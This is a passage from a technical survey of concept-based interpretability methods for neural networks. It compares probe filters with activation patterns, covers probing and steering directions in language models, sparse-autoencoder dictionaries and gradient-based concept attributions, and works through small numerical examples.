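In a second example, two experimental conditions differ by three units in the first channel and not at all in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier then weights the second channel twice as heavily as the first. This raises the correlation between its output and the condition to 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. But anyone who read the weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal is mainly in the second channel.

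Which vector is useful depends on the task. Engineers building a brain-computer interface to let a paralysed patient communicate need a filter that extracts the patient's intention accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, which shows where in the brain a function is located.

Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern if the part of the data it leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single filter w, the pattern is

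Σw / (w·Σw),

which is the displacement we get from M = Σ⁻¹. They point out that this is generally not the pseudo-inverse of the filter. For a linear concept function, that pseudo-inverse is the displacement of Concept Gradients. The two agree if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in brain recordings and just as unlikely in a trained network.

They tested this on simulated 64-channel recordings that were 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent one strong distractor, and the rest noise. Across 100 datasets, the patterns they calculated from classifiers had an average correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the filters themselves. Penalising large weights, or large numbers of weights, brought the filters closer to the true pattern, but they still put substantial weight on an area that had no signal.

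If two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one will also include channels that reflect the other. Haufe and colleagues consider such a map still interpretable, because the processes are statistically related. That is reasonable for mapping the brain, but the user of a concept derivative may want to know the effect of one process while the other stays fixed, which the pattern doesn't show.

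### Pattern-based concept activation vectors

An ordinary CAV is the normal of a linear classifier, which makes it a filter. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose using the pattern instead, which they find by modeling each coordinate of the activation as a linear function of the concept label and fitting the slopes by least squares. For yes-or-no labels, the result is the difference of means, which Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for its speed and stability. Pahde and colleagues prefer it because they expect its direction to be closer to the way activations move when the concept appears.

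The pattern and the filter respond in opposite ways to a change of scale. If we multiply one coordinate of every activation by 1,000, the same coordinate of the pattern becomes 1,000 times larger. In a filter trained by logistic regression without a penalty, the corresponding weight becomes 1,000 times smaller, because the product of weight and activation must stay the same to give the same predictions. The filter therefore turns away from the direction in which the activations now move. Rescaling the activations before training helps, but users often skip this step.

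Pahde and colleagues showed the consequence for TCAV in a two-dimensional experiment. The model's gradient was (1, −1) and the concept moved activations along (1, 1), so the sensitivity should have been zero. They added noise in one direction and then rotated that direction. The sensitivity along the pattern was zero at every angle, but the sensitivity along the filter varied with the angle and could be positive or negative, although neither the model nor the concept had changed.

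To test real networks, the researchers needed cases where they knew the true direction. They added a timestamp to some images of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and swapped one body part at a time in FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. They then compared each image's activation with and without the change, and treated the difference as the true direction for that image. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was. As expected, the filter was better at telling which images contained the concept.

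Pahde and colleagues also used the FunnyBirds data to test TCAV. They made ten classes of birds, each defined by a single part such as the wings or the beak, and chose all the other parts at random for every image. A network that classifies these birds well must rely on the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the average distance from 0.5 over the ten classes was 0.5, the largest possible, for the networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier gave smaller distances. On some images with the defining wings, noise in VGG16's filter outweighed the real effect and made the overall sensitivity negative.

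For a third network, ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached the maximum. The architecture may explain this, because the TCAV score at a ResNet's last convolutional layer is always 0 or 1, whatever the direction. The measure also ignores signs, so a CAV that made every sensitivity negative would get a perfect result too, even though it would have the wrong sign for the effect of the wings.

These controlled datasets also suit the pattern well. If everything else in the images varies independently of the concept, the difference between the two group means is the average change that adding the concept produces, apart from sampling error, so the pattern is almost certain to match the true direction. In ordinary photographs, concepts are correlated. The pattern corrects for variation unrelated to the concept, but it retains whatever usually accompanies the concept. The all-birds direction that Schnoor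 and colleagues computed, also a difference of means, mixed the attribute with differences between species. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

Pahde and colleagues also tested the directions by retraining the networks with a penalty on (∇f·v)², which pushes the derivative along v towards zero, to stop them from relying on the timestamps. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the prediction, as measured by a method that divides a prediction among pixels, fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when v was the pattern, but only to 0.54 when v was the best of the filters. In ResNet18, neither direction changed the share much. There, the pattern raised accuracy on images with added timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73, but accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76, so the penalty probably also suppressed something useful.

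### Why a probe doesn't determine a displacement

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the weights of a probe and a displacement of the activation are different kinds of object, though they are easily confused because both are lists with one number per coordinate. If we change coordinates by multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av, but the probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, to keep its output the same. Pahde and colleagues' example is a special case, in which one coordinate of v grows by a factor of 1,000 and the same coordinate of w shrinks by that factor.

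Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn every probe into a non-zero displacement and give the same physical movement in every coordinate system. The colour example shows why. The concept function is colour, so its gradient is (1, 0) in both the x₁, x₂ coordinates and the u, w coordinates. A rule that used only these numbers would have to return the same list, say (p, q), in both systems. In the first system, shape would change by q. In the second, w would change by q, so shape would change by p + q. The two agree only if p is zero, but then colour doesn't change, so the result isn't a concept displacement.

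An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, provides the missing information. If M is its matrix, the rule w → M⁻¹w turns a probe into a displacement. Setting M to the identity in every coordinate system gives the same displacements only if the systems differ by rotations, reflections and shifts. Scaling all coordinates by the same factor changes the displacements' lengths but not their directions. Stretching the coordinates unequally, as in most of the examples so far, can change their directions too.

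The difference of means needs no inner product. Because it is a difference between activations, it transforms as they do under a linear change of coordinates, so the derivative along it is the same in every linear coordinate system. Dividing the vector by its Euclidean length, as TCAV does, makes the size of the derivative depend on the coordinates, because that length does. The TCAV score is unaffected because it counts only the signs of the derivatives.

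Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network has particular weights, and that lengths and angles in its own coordinates are facts about it. But they note that some changes of coordinates alter the weights without altering the function the network computes. In the attention layers of a language model, for instance, the model compares vectors called queries and keys through their dot products. In basic attention, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. The angle between two keys can therefore differ between sets of weights that produce identical outputs. Yao and colleagues ask anyone who draws general conclusions from such angles to show that the angles stay the same across training runs. Concept derivatives based on ordinary length need the same check.

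### A length measure from the vocabulary

In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product, an inner product for language models that doesn't depend on arbitrary coordinates. It applies at the last layer, where the model has turned the text so far into a context vector λ. Every token y (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector γ(y), and the model scores y as the next token by taking the dot product λ·γ(y). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

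The coordinates of these vectors are arbitrary in the way Yao and colleagues describe. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀, replacing γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀) and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves every probability unchanged. The replacement shifts the scores of all tokens by the same amount, and softmax cancels that shift.

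For example, we could double the first coordinate of every token vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector. If the concept function is λ₁ + λ₂, the shortest displacement that raises it by 1 is (½, ½) before this change and (0.8, 0.2) after it, with both measured in the original coordinates. The derivative of an output that depends only on λ₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the model makes the same predictions.

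Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) identifies three claims in this work: that all the pairs for a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. The causal inner product links the three, so the same direction can be used both to measure the concept and to change it. Its main requirement is that "causally separable" concepts, which can vary independently of each other, are at right angles. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

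This requirement matters for derivatives because the shortest displacement that changes one concept also changes another unless the two are orthogonal. For concept functions g and h and a length measure M, they are orthogonal when ∇h·M⁻¹∇g = 0. There is little reason to expect separate concepts to meet this condition under ordinary length, but the causal inner product is defined so that they do.

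However, the requirement alone leaves M largely undetermined. Thirty separable concepts give 435 conditions, one for each pair, while a symmetric matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million free entries. Park and colleagues therefore also assume that the values of separable concepts are independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads them to use Γ, the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. The squared length of a movement v of the context vector is then v·Γv.

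Moving the context vector by v changes the score of token y by v·γ(y), and v·Γv is the variance of these changes across the vocabulary. A movement is short by this measure if it changes the scores of most tokens by nearly the same amount, which hardly affects the probabilities. For gender, the concept function could be the score of "queen" minus the score of "king", whose gradient is γ(queen) − γ(king). The shortest movement raises this difference by one unit with the least variance in score changes across the vocabulary. It is the same movement whatever A we choose, because Γ changes along with the token vectors.

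The displacement given by M = Γ generally differs from the one given by M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of activations. Under Σ⁻¹, a movement is long if it is unusual in the data, while under Γ it is long if it has a large effect on the model's scores. Both are sensible measures of change that don't depend on arbitrary coordinates, but they can give different derivatives for the same concept.

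Lee and colleagues identify several limits to the approach. The theory relies on the direct link between context vectors and token scores, which exists only at the last layer, so it doesn't justify using the same inner product at earlier layers. Defining concepts by word pairs doesn't suit those without a natural opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone must also judge which concepts are separable, and the vocabulary may not vary them independently.

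The main evidence came from the language model LLaMA-2-7B, in which directions for separable concepts, such as gender and English-to-French translation, were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues consider this weak evidence because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Golechha and colleagues also showed that whitening, which makes coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. Measuring length with Γ amounts to whitening the token vectors, so the same result could appear even if the model had no particular arrangement of concepts. This criticism applies to the evidence about how models represent concepts. The inner product is still a well-defined measure of length, and its use in a derivative depends on whether the user accepts its assumptions.

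### Probing and steering in language models

Do the directions for reading a concept and for changing it differ in practice? Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this in three language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the mean activations of texts with and without the concept, and Σ_W is the covariance within the two groups. (The number λ is unrelated to the context vector above.) A small λ gives a direction that corrects for correlated noise, as a good classifier does, while a large λ gives the difference of means.

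In the example a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n, with a yes-or-no concept c and noise n of variance 1, this family is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). It is near the reader, (1, −1), when λ is close to zero, passes through (2, −1) at λ = 1, and approaches the direction of the movement, (1, 0), as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker also show that the pattern of the best classifier at the small-λ end is proportional to Δμ, so the family runs from a filter to that filter's pattern.

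The experiments used two main concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. They measured how well each direction separated new texts with and without the concept, and how much steering with it, which means adding it to the activations, changed the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, the behavioural measure was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer compared with the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words compared with negative ones.

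A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so the comparison needs a common strength. Sadeghi and Becker chose the strength of each direction so that all directions had the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities after 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They gave λ in units of τ, the average variance within the groups per coordinate. Probing was best at τ or 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The steering effects, as a multiple of the effect of the difference of means, were:

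| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

In all six rows, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The same pattern held in 59 of them, although in four of these the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference of means had no useful effect.

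The difference of means wasn't always the best steering direction. For sentiment, intermediate directions were clearly stronger. But the probe used long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The overall separation between probing and steering remained in all six cases.

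They also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps that they fitted between the two models' activations on neutral text. A displacement goes through the map from the first model to the second, while a probe needs the transpose of the map from the second to the first, in line with the distinction Yao and colleagues draw. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, and transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral ones.

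These experiments are good evidence that a direction can be excellent for reading a concept and poor for changing a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the difference of means is the right concept displacement. Sadeghi and Becker compare effects at an equal side effect, whereas a concept derivative compares them per unit of the concept. For small pushes, the side effect grows with the square of the strength, so holding it fixed means fixing the push's length under another measure, with its own matrix F. The push with the largest effect for a given length is then proportional to F⁻¹∇f, which doesn't involve the concept. A direction may therefore steer well partly because it changes other things that affect the answer.

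Their pushes were also finite. For LLaMA and Qwen, the difference of means at the chosen strength was a tenth as long as the activation, and the model's response to a step of that size can differ from its slope at the starting point. Sadeghi and Becker could predict much of the result with a simple linear rule, in which only the part of the push along Δμ matters. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects across the family, but their sizes were sometimes far off. For truthfulness in Gemma at λ = τ, the rule predicted an effect 0.33 times that of the difference of means, while the measured effect was 0.64 times. To find out how much of this gap comes from the size of the step, one would have to compute the derivative ∇f·w_λ for the same directions and compare it with the steering effects.

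## Several concepts at once and learned dictionaries

A user who has named several concepts can choose directly which of them stay fixed. For example, they can ask how the gull score would change if the breast became whiter while the belly, the bill and every other named concept stayed the same. The answer can be very different from the slope for the white breast on its own.

### Alone, or with the other concepts held fixed

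Bai and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output y = x₀ + x₁ and two concepts, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. If x₀ is the whiteness of the breast and x₁ is the whiteness of a patch next to it that is a tenth of the size, then c₀ describes the breast alone, and c₁ adds up the whiteness of both areas, weighted by size.

If we take each concept separately and use the shortest displacement, the slope is 1 for c₀ and 1.1/1.01, or about 1.09, for c₁. (The paper prints 1.01 for the second, apparently by mistake.) Together, the concepts determine both inputs, because x₁ = 10(c₁ − c₀). Substituting gives y = −9c₀ + 10c₁, so the slopes are −9 and 10 when we treat the concepts jointly.

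| What rises by one unit | Displacement | Change in c₀ | Change in c₁ | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀, taken alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c₁, taken alone | (0.99, 0.10) | 0.99 | 1 | 1.09 |
| c₀, with c₁ fixed | (1, −10) | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| c₁, with c₀ fixed | (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 10 |

All four slopes are correct, but they measure different changes. If the breast whitens by one unit and the patch stays the same, the total rises too and the output rises by 1. To whiten the breast by one unit without changing the total, we must darken the patch by ten units, and the output then falls by 9. The slope of −9 therefore doesn't mean that the model treats a white breast as evidence against a gull. The two kinds of slope are also consistent, since in every row the change in y is −9 times the change in c₀ plus 10 times the change in c₁.

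For a longer list of concepts, let u be the part of ∇gᵢ perpendicular to the gradients of all the other concepts. The shortest displacement that raises concept i by one unit and leaves the others unchanged is u/‖u‖². If all the gradients are perpendicular to each other, u equals ∇gᵢ and the joint slope equals the separate one. If ∇gᵢ is nearly parallel to another concept's gradient, u is short and the displacement is long. For two concepts whose gradients form an angle θ, the displacement is 1/sin θ times as long as it would be for one concept alone. In the example, the angle is about 6 degrees, so the displacement is about ten times as long.

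Long displacements make joint slopes large and unstable. If the second concept were x₀ + 0.05x₁, the joint slopes would be −19 and 20. If it were x₀ − 0.1x₁, they would be 11 and −10, with both signs reversed. The separate slope of the second concept would change much less, to 1.05 or 0.89. A concept function learned from examples could easily contain errors of this size. If the two concepts had the same gradient, (1, 0), no displacement could raise one and leave the other fixed, and the pseudo-inverse would give each a slope of ½. The same trouble arises in a regression with two strongly correlated predictors.

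Bai and colleagues compared the two calculations on the bird photographs, using the same 112 attributes as before. The joint calculation cut local recall@30 from 0.612 to 0.345 and global recall@30 from 0.783 to 0.409. A random ranking would score about 0.27, so the joint slopes recovered little of what the annotators marked.

This is a good reason to use separate slopes to list a bird's attributes, but it doesn't show that they describe the classifier better. The annotators recorded what they could see, whereas a joint slope measures what an attribute adds when the other 111 stay fixed. A gull's white breast may add little once its white belly and white throat are fixed, and its small joint slope would then count as a failure on the benchmark. But the low recall could also come from instability, since many of the attributes are closely related. Retraining the concept models with different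 random seeds would help distinguish the two explanations, because unstable slopes would change between runs.

### Writing the activation as a sum

Another way to fix what else changes is to write the whole activation as a sum of parts:

a = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₖdₖ + e.

Here b is a constant base, each d is a learned direction, each z is a coefficient giving the amount of that direction in the activation, and e is the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. The set of directions is called a dictionary. If zᵢ rises by one unit and every other term stays the same, the activation moves by dᵢ, so the concept displacement is dᵢ and the derivative of the output is ∇f·dᵢ. We don't need a pseudo-inverse or a measure of length. The joint calculation above is a special case in which the directions are (1, −10) and (0, 10) and the coefficients are c₀ and c₁.

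The choice of displacement has not gone away, because someone still has to choose the dictionary. In the two-pixel example, the activation was (3, 2) and the gradient of the gull score was (2, 4). Two dictionaries both reproduce this activation exactly:

| Directions | Coefficients | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 6 |

In both dictionaries, the second coefficient equals a₂, the activation's second number. The output's slope with respect to this coefficient is 4 in the first dictionary and 6 in the second, because increasing it in the second dictionary also increases a₁.

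### Finding concepts in images

Researchers usually learn the directions from a model's activations, without concept labels. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) show that several well-known methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Each fits directions and coefficients to a set of activations by minimizing the squared reconstruction error.

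ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, automates the choice of concepts for TCAV. It cuts images of one class into segments, resizes each segment, fills in the surroundings with a fixed value and runs the result through the network. It then clusters the activations by similarity, discards outliers and treats each remaining cluster as a concept. As a dictionary, ACE allows each segment only one non-zero coefficient, which equals 1. We can still compute a slope along a cluster's direction, but the slope describes a gradual change, while a segment's coefficient can only be 0 or 1.

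In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues replace the clusters with graded amounts of each concept. They take random crops of the images that a network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and collect the activations in a matrix A. They then approximate A by UWᵀ, where U and W are smaller matrices with no negative entries. The columns of W are the concept directions, and each row of U contains the coefficients for one crop. For a new image, they keep W fixed and find the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce its activation. If a concept is hard to understand, they repeat the procedure at an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest.

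In one example, a ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in its training images of shovels. A heatmap could have highlighted the same regions without showing which concepts the network had detected there.

CRAFT multiplies the concepts' coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the class score varies. Fel and colleagues use this method instead of ranking concepts by ∇f·dᵢ because they consider gradients too noisy, especially far from the output. A concept's importance is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when all the other coefficients are fixed. When they removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with one based on TCAV scores. The test somewhat favours their measure, since both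 make large changes to the coefficients by shrinking them towards zero, whereas gradients describe the effect of small changes. The measure has no sign, so it can't distinguish a concept that raises the score from one that lowers it.

Fel and colleagues use derivatives to locate a concept in the image. This requires the gradient of a coefficient with respect to the activation, which differs from the direction dᵢ. They compute this gradient by differentiating the conditions that the best coefficients must satisfy, then use the chain rule to continue back to the pixels. Using a pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ instead would ignore the rule that coefficients can't be negative.

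Another experiment tested whether explanations from CRAFT and ACE help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. A score of 1 means people with explanations did no better than a group without them. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15. Neither method helped with a classifier of two kinds of fox, where CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78.

### Sparse autoencoders

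In language models, researchers mostly learn dictionaries with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks with two parts. The encoder computes the coefficients from the activation, typically as zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·a + βᵢ), and the decoder adds up the directions, weighted by these coefficients. A direction together with its coefficient is called a feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. There are usually far more features than coordinates in the activation. One dictionary for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 32,768 features for activations of 768 numbers.

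The encoder uses the vector wᵢ to compute the coefficient zᵢ, and zᵢ multiplies the direction dᵢ in the sum, so the two vectors are related much like a filter and its pattern. If we treat zᵢ as a concept function, its shortest displacement is wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖², which generally differs from dᵢ. Adding dᵢ to an activation leaves every other coefficient fixed in the sum we wrote down, but if we run the encoder again on the new activation, other coefficients will usually change too, because 32,768 coefficients can't vary independently in a space of 768 dimensions.

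Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such slopes to find the features behind particular answers of a small language model, Pythia-70M. For a sentence beginning "The teacher", the output could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They multiplied each feature's slope by the change in its coefficient when "teacher" becomes "teachers", to estimate how much the feature contributes to the difference in output between the two sentences. One backward pass gives all the slopes. A feature with a steep slope contributes nothing if its coefficient doesn't change. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) points out that a large coefficient doesn't show a large influence either, and also uses gradients to estimate influence.

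These estimates were accurate in most of Pythia-70M but too low in its earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations in those layers, a method called integrated gradients. On a set of tasks that involved matching verbs to subjects, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

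The comparison makes the features look better than they are, because some of these nodes were reconstruction errors. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of the activations, and each one is a whole vector with no interpretation. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the main stream of activations between layers, the model performed much worse. A dictionary with a small reconstruction error can therefore still miss something the model depends on.

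### Whether the concepts account for the output

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of completeness. The first is whether the coefficients contain enough information to recover the model's output. The second is whether the contributions an explanation assigns to the concepts, plus a baseline for when all coefficients are zero, add up to that output.

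For the first meaning, they replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the model's later layers on that. The typical difference between the new output and the original is the fidelity error. They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The completeness error is the error that remains after replacing the later layers with the best possible function of the coefficients. L is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change in the activation. A perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees completeness, and a good one guarantees near-completeness if L is small.

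They measured how loose these bounds are on a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from five methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the upper bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. Replacing the later layers with the best function they could train reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent.

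For the second meaning, the simplest contribution is the coefficient times its slope. If the map from the coefficients to the output is affine, these contributions add up exactly to the output for the reconstructed activation. Removing a concept or adding it to the baseline then gives the same contribution. This applies to CRAFT and sparse autoencoders when the explained output is a class score and only a linear layer follows.

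When the function is curved, the sum can be wrong. The gull score 2a₁ + a₂² is 10 at the activation (3, 2) and its baseline is 0, but the coefficients times the slopes add up to 3·2 + 2·4 = 14. The sum is 4 too high because a₂² is steeper at 2 than it is on average between 0 and 2. Kůr and colleagues prove a bound on such errors too, but for a curved decoder the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

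Reconstruction can also affect the slopes. If a dictionary reproduced (3, 2) as (3, 1.5), the gradient there would be (2, 3), and the slope along (0, 1) would be 3 instead of 4. Kůr and colleagues take gradients at the reconstruction, while Marks and colleagues keep the error term in the sum and take gradients at the original activation. The second seems better for explaining the original model.

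Completeness doesn't determine the right dictionary. Both dictionaries for the gull activation are complete, yet they give a₂ different slopes. Using the activation's coordinates as concepts would also give a perfectly complete dictionary, but it wouldn't make the activation easier to understand. Kůr and colleagues therefore leave the meaning of the concepts to a separate evaluation.

### Testing the slopes in language models

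The most direct test of ∇f·dᵢ is to change a feature and measure the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) did this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* with GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They compared the slope with the coefficient of a linear probe that predicts the output from how strongly dᵢ is present at the final token.

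For small steps along dᵢ, the median ratio of the measured response to the slope was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. Calculus guarantees close agreement for sufficiently small steps, so this mainly confirms that the steps were small enough. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Guo and colleagues had picked these features for their large coefficients, which exaggerates the gap. For features they picked with a different statistical test, the median ratio of the slope to the probe coefficient was still only 3 to 5 per cent.

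The larger changes are more informative. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the slope had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the response differed from the prediction by more than half for most of them. Guo and colleagues also set individual features to zero throughout the text. When this had any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly 91 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe scores below 50 per cent partly because it reads only the final token. It therefore often predicts no effect for a feature that is active earlier in the text, which they count as wrong.

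The probe and the gradient can disagree for the same reason as in the earlier case of two inputs that are always equal. The probe's answer is right when both inputs rise together, and the gradient's answer is right when we edit only one of them. More data of the same kind can't resolve the disagreement, because we could add a term to the model that is zero at every activation in the data but still changes the slope in the direction of the edit.

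The difference also affects which features people choose. Guo and colleagues compared feature rankings across 28 combinations of model and task. Ranking by slope put the most influential feature first in 16 of them, compared with 3 for the statistical test and 1 for the probe coefficient.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a less favourable result for GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive from the feature coefficients, and scored the features with three attribution methods, including integrated gradients. When the classifier was a small neural network, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods predicted the direction of the effects.

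This is good evidence that methods can agree and still be wrong, but weak evidence against gradients. The attributions explained the added classifier, while the measured effects were changes in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful", so the function being differentiated was not the one being tested. Guo and colleagues differentiated the output they measured, which probably explains much of the difference between the results.

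Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to insert or delete a sentiment. The attributions identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. We should expect this gap because each score multiplies a slope by a coefficient's distance from its average. A deletion often leaves the relevant feature inactive, and since most features are inactive in most texts, its coefficient is then close to average. The slope ∇f·dᵢ need not be small when the feature is inactive.

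Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a way to tell when a slope will poorly predict the effect of a larger change. For a change δ in the activation, the first-order estimate is ∇f·δ, and the largest part of its error is usually the second-order term, ½δ·Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the gull example, removing a₂ means δ = (0, −2). The slope predicts a change of −8, the second-order term is 4, and the true change is −4. The score is 0.5, which correctly indicates a large error.

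They found that the curvature comes mostly from the layers after the change. Corrections based only on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested parts of the network such as attention heads, and left the extra curvature of a sparse autoencoder's encoder to future work. The encoder's curvature doesn't matter for a fixed step along dᵢ, because the encoder doesn't affect how the later layers respond.

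### Matching a feature to a human concept

Even an accurate slope belongs to a numbered feature. To call it the effect of "white breast", someone has to show that the feature and the concept match. People usually look at the inputs that activate the feature most and give it a name. A feature that responds to white breasts may also respond to snow, and a dictionary may spread one concept over several features. (Some concepts may also need more than one dimension.)

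These human labels can be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. But a label can be good enough for this purpose even if the feature's slope is not that of the concept alone.

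The features also depend on details of the training. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in dictionary size, sparsity or starting weights can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors. They propose checking a dictionary against concept directions that another model learned from human labels. If a few features, added together in positive amounts, reproduce the direction for "white breast", the dictionary has probably captured something like that concept. If the combination is α₁d₁ + α₂d₂, the slope of the model's output along it is α₁∇f·d₁ + α₂∇f·d₂, so the user can compute the concept's effect from the features' effects.

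But the directions learned from labels are probe weights, while the d's are displacements, so whether they match depends on the coordinates used for the activation. Comparing the features' coefficients with the human concept's scores across many images avoids this problem, and some of Rocchi and colleagues' measures do this. Even if the scores matched perfectly, they would not determine the displacement, just as the second coefficient does not in the two gull dictionaries.

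## What the methods assume about how concepts are encoded

A concept activation vector is one fixed direction, and a dictionary represents the activation as a sum of fixed directions. Slopes along these directions describe a concept correctly only if the network encodes the concept in roughly the same form. Concept Gradients makes weaker assumptions about the encoding, but a method that allows every possible encoding can find almost any concept in almost any network.

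### Four assumptions

People who say that a network represents a concept may mean any of four things:

- The concept is decodable, so some function of the activation predicts it.
- The concept is linearly decodable, so a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts it.
- The concept has a common direction, so raising it by one unit moves the activation by the same vector for every input.
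- The network uses the concept, so its output changes when we change the concept's encoding.

Even when a concept can be decoded linearly, increasing it may move the activation in different directions from different starting points. For example, if the activation is (c, c²), its first coordinate gives the concept c exactly, but the activation moves along (1, 2c) as c increases. That direction is (1, 0) at c = 0 and (1, 6) at c = 3.

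A common direction doesn't guarantee linear decodability either. Suppose the activation is a single number c + n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is an unrelated quantity that can be 0, 2 or 4. Adding the concept always raises the activation by 1. The concept is perfectly decodable, because it is present exactly when the activation is odd, but it isn't linearly decodable, because no single threshold separates 1, 3 and 5 from 0, 2 and 4.

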